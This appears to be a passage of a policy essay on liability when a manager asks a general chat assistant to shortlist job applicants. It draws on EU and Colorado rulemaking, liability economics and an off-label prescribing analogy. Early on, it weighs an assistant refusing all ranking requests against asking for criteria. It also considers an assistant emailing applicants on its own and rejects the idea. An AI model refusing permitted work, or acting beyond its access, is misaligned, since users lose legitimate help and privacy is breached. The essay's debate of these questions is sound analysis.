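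Refusing every request to rank applicants is harder to justify. It would be strong evidence in the EU that the maker didn't intend its assistant for hiring, and it would enforce a ban in the usage policy. But applicants benefit only if the manager then chooses a better method than asking the assistant. Some managers would read the CVs carefully, while others would skim them or use an older or smaller model, possibly one with larger order effects and no safeguards. Nobody seems to have measured how many managers would do each, so it's unclear whether refusing would protect applicants.

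An assistant that refuses the manager could also refuse people who aren't choosing anyone, such as a job-seeker who pastes in her own CV and asks how she compares with a typical applicant, or a rejected applicant who wants to know whether a shortlist looks fair. On present evidence, it seems better for the assistant to ask for criteria by default and let the manager continue than to refuse, except where the criterion is unlawful.

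### Outside the chat

An assistant can draft a notice to the twelve applicants, but it can't check whether the manager sends it, whether the manager opened the CVs, or who got the job. It also can't appoint a second person to reconsider a rejection or make the firm reopen the shortlist.

The CVs probably contain the applicants' email addresses, so an assistant with access to email could in theory write to them. That would be a bad idea because it would reveal a private conversation and use the applicants' data for a purpose nobody had agreed to. Also, with the recogniser described above, about four out of five alarms would concern no real decision, and some messages would go to people who had never applied for anything.

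A firm could solve this by connecting an assistant to its recruitment system and having it send approved notices, record the criteria and pass complaints to a named reviewer. Someone at the firm would then have chosen and configured the tool and accepted responsibility for it, so the manager's use would no longer be ad hoc.

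## Who should carry the duty?

The duty to protect the nine rejected applicants could fall on the manager, the firm or the assistant's maker, or on nobody beyond those already liable for discrimination. The economics of accident law offers one way to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one from liability encourages it to invest too little in prevention.

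Here, each party can reduce a different part of the harm. The manager can read the CVs before accepting the assistant's answer. The firm can order its managers to do so, and the maker can change how the assistant responds to all of them.

### The person who asks

One argument for placing the duty on users is that only the manager knows what the request is for. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) observed that the professional user of a general-purpose system, not its provider, determines how risky the use is. A duty on users would also reach the landlord with one flat, who has no employer to share it with. And the most useful precaution, reading the twelve CVs, takes perhaps an hour.

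The main objection to giving users the duty is that they know their purpose but not the tool's faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users may not know about failures already identified by others further up the supply chain. For example, a manager can't guard against an assistant that favours the last CV it reads if nobody has told them it does this.

Surveys suggest that few people want users to bear most of the responsibility. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 48.9% of participants said regulators and governments should address the risks, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named end users. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave users at most "moderate" responsibility and rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. Both surveys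 covered AI risks in general, so they are weak evidence about hiring, where the user makes the decision.

But some duties require no technical knowledge. Anyone can read every CV and tell applicants that AI played a part. There is no obvious alternative to placing such duties on the landlord personally. A personal penalty for an employee, such as the manager, could backfire by giving them another reason to hide the chat from the firm.

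### The employer or public body

The firm gains from the hire, and it can train managers, forbid certain uses and keep records. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) warns policymakers against treating providers' duties as a complete substitute for authority further down the chain. It distinguishes who may release a dangerous capability from who may authorise a particular action in a business and what proof must be kept afterwards. OpenAI decides whether to release a model, but only the firm can decide whether its managers may use it to shortlist applicants and what records they must keep.

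Three US advocacy groups, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, would give employers extensive duties. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), submitted for the Colorado rulemaking, they accept that using ChatGPT doesn't automatically bring a decision under the law. But they want the law to apply whenever someone uses a ChatGPT score or prediction in the decision, and they would not exempt an employer because a human acted as a final "rubber stamp".

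The groups also want a risk assessment before deployment and a much fuller notice describing the weight given to each personal characteristic, the training data and the procedures for ongoing testing. A company that sells screening software might be able to supply all this, but the manager with twelve CVs couldn't, so these proposals would amount to a ban for ad hoc users.

Business groups object to the cost. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) warns that small businesses may have to give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market. One of Crenshaw's examples is convincing. The August draft rules would not let a subordinate of the original decision-maker carry out the human review. If the owner of a 40-person firm chose the shortlist, no one else at the firm could review it, because they are all the owner's subordinates.

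That is a good reason to relax the rule on reviewers, but not to move the duty away from the firm. A more serious objection is that a firm can't supervise a chat on a manager's own phone. But employers are already responsible for managers who discriminate despite orders not to, and that responsibility gives them a reason to train and check their staff.

### The company that makes the assistant

The maker of an assistant can reach people whom no employer supervises. A single change to the assistant affects managers, landlords and officials at once, and it is easy to foresee that they will use it for consequential decisions.

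Helberger and Diakopoulos argued that duties that start only when someone uses a general system in a high-risk area come too late, because faults in the data or the model will already have spread to many applications. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that some risks are easier to address once, in the model, than separately in every product built on it. They add that some US software companies have shifted risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users have little practical control.

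By contrast, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT*, wanted regulation to focus on concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model, although they thought non-discrimination rules might apply to the model's developer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a general reluctance to hold developers of general-purpose systems liable for later harms when those systems have substantial lawful uses. A developer liable for every bad shortlist of job applicants might well stop its assistant from discussing applicants at all.

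Helberger and Diakopoulos also saw the danger of over-regulation, so they proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties. Providers would regularly monitor for harm to society, as very large online platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act, and regulators would check whether the providers' contract terms were fair and adequate.

The EU has since gone some way in this direction. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* defends the Act on the ground that lawmakers added a dedicated regime for general-purpose AI during the negotiations. But that regime focuses on other risks. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful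 manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so they could include biased or arbitrary advice about job applicants, but it is not on the mandatory list.

The maker of a chat assistant also has a harder time blaming a long supply chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* deals with recruitment systems built on another company's model, where the company that builds the system is responsible for its compliance but may lack the information it needs from the model's maker. When a manager uses ChatGPT, OpenAI makes both the model and the assistant, so there is no separate company in between.

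Any duty on the provider should cover only what the provider controls, such as how the assistant responds to a request for a shortlist and what the provider tests and publishes. It would be unfair to make the provider guarantee that the manager read the CVs.

### Nobody beyond discrimination law

Managers have long asked colleagues, spouses and search engines about job applicants, and the law doesn't normally require them to tell the applicants. Discrimination law applies to the decision regardless of where the advice came from. A separate duty for AI can also have perverse results, since a careful manager who consults a chatbot would have to notify applicants, but a prejudiced manager who follows a hunch would not.

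Several trade associations want Colorado to move towards this position. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) asks for a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act if a human "retains full decision authority", even if that person consults the output. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, proposes a narrower exemption for such tools when people use them to summarise, translate, draft or organise information. AFSA (2026), which represents financial services companies, complains that the Act duplicates federal consumer protection law.

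CCIA's submission helps the manager less than the presumption suggests. One of its examples of clear material influence is a tool that ranks job applicants when the employer interviews only the top-ranked ones, which is almost exactly what the manager did. CCIA also proposes considering whether the human "actually exercises discretion", so the authority to ignore a ranking would not be enough if the manager never used it. But an outsider can rarely tell whether the person with that authority used any judgement, even though it is easy to see who had it.

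CCIA would also protect the assistant's maker. It argues that publishing use cases that happen to include hiring, or receiving customers' questions about such uses, should not by itself bring a tool under the law. If Colorado accepted both this and the presumption, neither the firm nor the maker would have a duty under the Act for many ad hoc decisions. Shavell's principle predicts too little prevention in that situation.

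The drafting history does little to support CCIA's view of whose intention counts. The AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a bill proposed in March, would have excluded a chatbot that was not "intended to be used" in a consequential decision. The Act uses the phrase "intended by a person", and the added words make it harder to argue that only the maker's intention matters.

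The main objection to relying on discrimination law is that people have to know enough to use it. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay point out that without disclosure, applicants must prove both that a tool played a part and how it affected the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI-related harms, partly because they are hard to trace to specific design choices. An assistant's odd preference could also count against the same person at many firms, whereas a colleague's affects only one firm's applicants.

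Defenders of existing law can reply that a saved chat is good evidence, but such evidence helps only the few applicants who sue.

### What off-label prescribing suggests

Medicine has long dealt with products used for unapproved purposes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label. Doctors may also prescribe it for other uses, known as off-label uses, but its maker generally may not promote them. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that off-label use made up about 21% of prescribing by office-based doctors for the drugs they studied, and that 73% of this use had little or no scientific support.

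The comparison works well for marketing. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, for whom the FDA had not approved it. A company that advertises its assistant for ranking CVs while its terms forbid that use deserves no more sympathy than GlaxoSmithKline. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly argues, about ChatGPT's health product, that a manufacturer can't avoid FDA oversight merely by stating what it intends.

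However, FDA rules have stated since 2021 that a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows doctors prescribe the drug that way. Colorado treats developers similarly. The European Commission's draft guidelines go further by requiring a maker that can foresee the use to rule it out consistently.

Even the ban on promotion has limits. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned on free speech grounds a salesman's conviction for off-label promotion. A US ban on truthfully advertising an assistant's ability to compare CVs could face the same challenge.

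The comparison fails on several points that would otherwise protect the person affected:

- A drug has passed clinical trials for at least one use before a doctor tries another. No authority has approved a general assistant for any decision about people.
- The doctor has a licence and owes a duty of care to the patient, who can ask questions and refuse. The manager works for the firm, and the applicants are not in the room.
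- A prescription leaves a record and normally passes through a pharmacist. If the drug harms the patient, the patient may well notice, whereas a rejected applicant can't tell a bad shortlist from a good one.

These differences are reasons to require more of ad hoc users than the law requires of doctors, but ad hoc users are less able to meet such requirements. Professional training hasn't solved the problem in medicine either. Davis (2024) examined off-label use of AI medical devices and concluded that the US legal system does not support proper use of these devices.

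The maker of an assistant is also in a different position from a drug company, which has no part in the consultation. The assistant receives the request and the CVs and can respond before anyone suffers harm, which makes it more like a pharmacist. Some US courts expect pharmacists to warn patients of dangers evident from information they already have, and to refuse a clearly dangerous prescription while continuing to serve the patient. By analogy, an assistant's maker should do more than advertise responsibly.

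Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, would copy another feature of medicine, the combination of regulation and product liability, in which lawsuits and regulation inform each other. That could work for injuries that people notice, but regulators would learn little about shortlists, because rejected applicants rarely sue.

### Four proposals, and who could detect a breach

**A light duty of notice for small users.** A landlord or small employer could meet a duty of notice with one sentence in the advertisement or the reply to applicants, saying that AI will help compare them and that they can ask for a person to look again. They would not need to provide an impact assessment or describe the training data.

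Hardly anyone could detect a missing notice. The applicants don't know about the chat, the assistant's maker can't see the landlord's emails, and a regulator would have to rely on a colleague or housemate to report it. Suppose the notice costs $50 of someone's time and one missing notice in a thousand comes to light. A landlord who considered only the money would comply only if the penalty exceeded $50,000, which is far too much for leaving out one sentence. Many people obey easy rules without such a threat. But a cautious employer might post the notice permanently, whether or not it uses AI, and applicants would then learn nothing from it.

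Colorado's right to cure violations weakens deterrence further. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay argue that a violation usually can't be cured once someone else has the job or the flat, and they want the Attorney General to allow cures only rarely.

Providers could have a duty to address the decisions that people will foreseeably use their assistants to make. They would have to test how their assistants handle requests to choose between people, correct the faults they find and publish the results. They might also have to make their assistants ask for job-related criteria by default.

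This is by far the easiest of the four duties to enforce. A regulator or researcher could open an ordinary account, send 1,000 invented shortlisting requests and count how often the assistant asks what the job requires. If it does so 900 times, the true rate for such requests is very probably between 88% and 92%. Nobody would have to read a real manager's chats. The test requests would have to look realistic, since models often recognise a test. The maker of a downloadable model would still have no control over modified copies.

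Requiring the maker to monitor individual users would be a mistake. To find the few managers who break the rules, it would have to examine everyone's conversations about other people, and it would still miss whatever happens outside the chat.

**A safe harbour for approved workplace assistants.** CCIA and Crenshaw asked for safe harbours, but mainly for companies that already follow comparable rules elsewhere, such as California's privacy rules. California's rules don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved, so such a safe harbour could indirectly bring California's higher threshold into Colorado.

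A safe harbour for approved assistants would instead reward employers for moving these chats out of personal accounts. The employer would have to provide a company account, train its managers, and set and enforce a rule on decisions about people. In return, it would pay no penalty for a first missing notice if a manager broke the rule. It would still be liable for discrimination, because otherwise applicants could lose existing rights through a policy document.

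The employer could detect many breaches by checking a sample of chats in company accounts, and a regulator could ask to see the training records and the results of those checks. Neither the employer nor the regulator would see a chat on the manager's own phone. The checks would also have to be limited, because employees ask assistants about private matters too. This proposal could still reduce secret use if the approved assistant is convenient enough that managers have little reason to avoid it.

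**Record-keeping by default.** Business accounts could automatically keep the request, the answer and the model's version for three years, the period Colorado's Act requires for deployers' records. These records would refer to the CVs without copying them, and the manager would add who made the final choice and why. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in Colorado, also calls for records of what human reviewers considered.

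Crenshaw objects that detailed records of human reviews could expose businesses in later lawsuits. The objection has some merit, because a careless phrase in an honest record can look damaging in court. But in a later submission on Colorado's interim rules, Crenshaw welcomed the chance for employers to rebut the presumption of material influence with evidence from the time of the decision. An employer without records would have little such evidence.

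Nobody is likely to notice a missing record until an applicant, court or regulator asks for it. The law could therefore let a court assume that a missing record would have counted against the employer. That would be fair for a company account, where the employer controls the settings. For a manager's personal account, it would be fair only if the employer had tolerated such use or made no real effort to prevent it.
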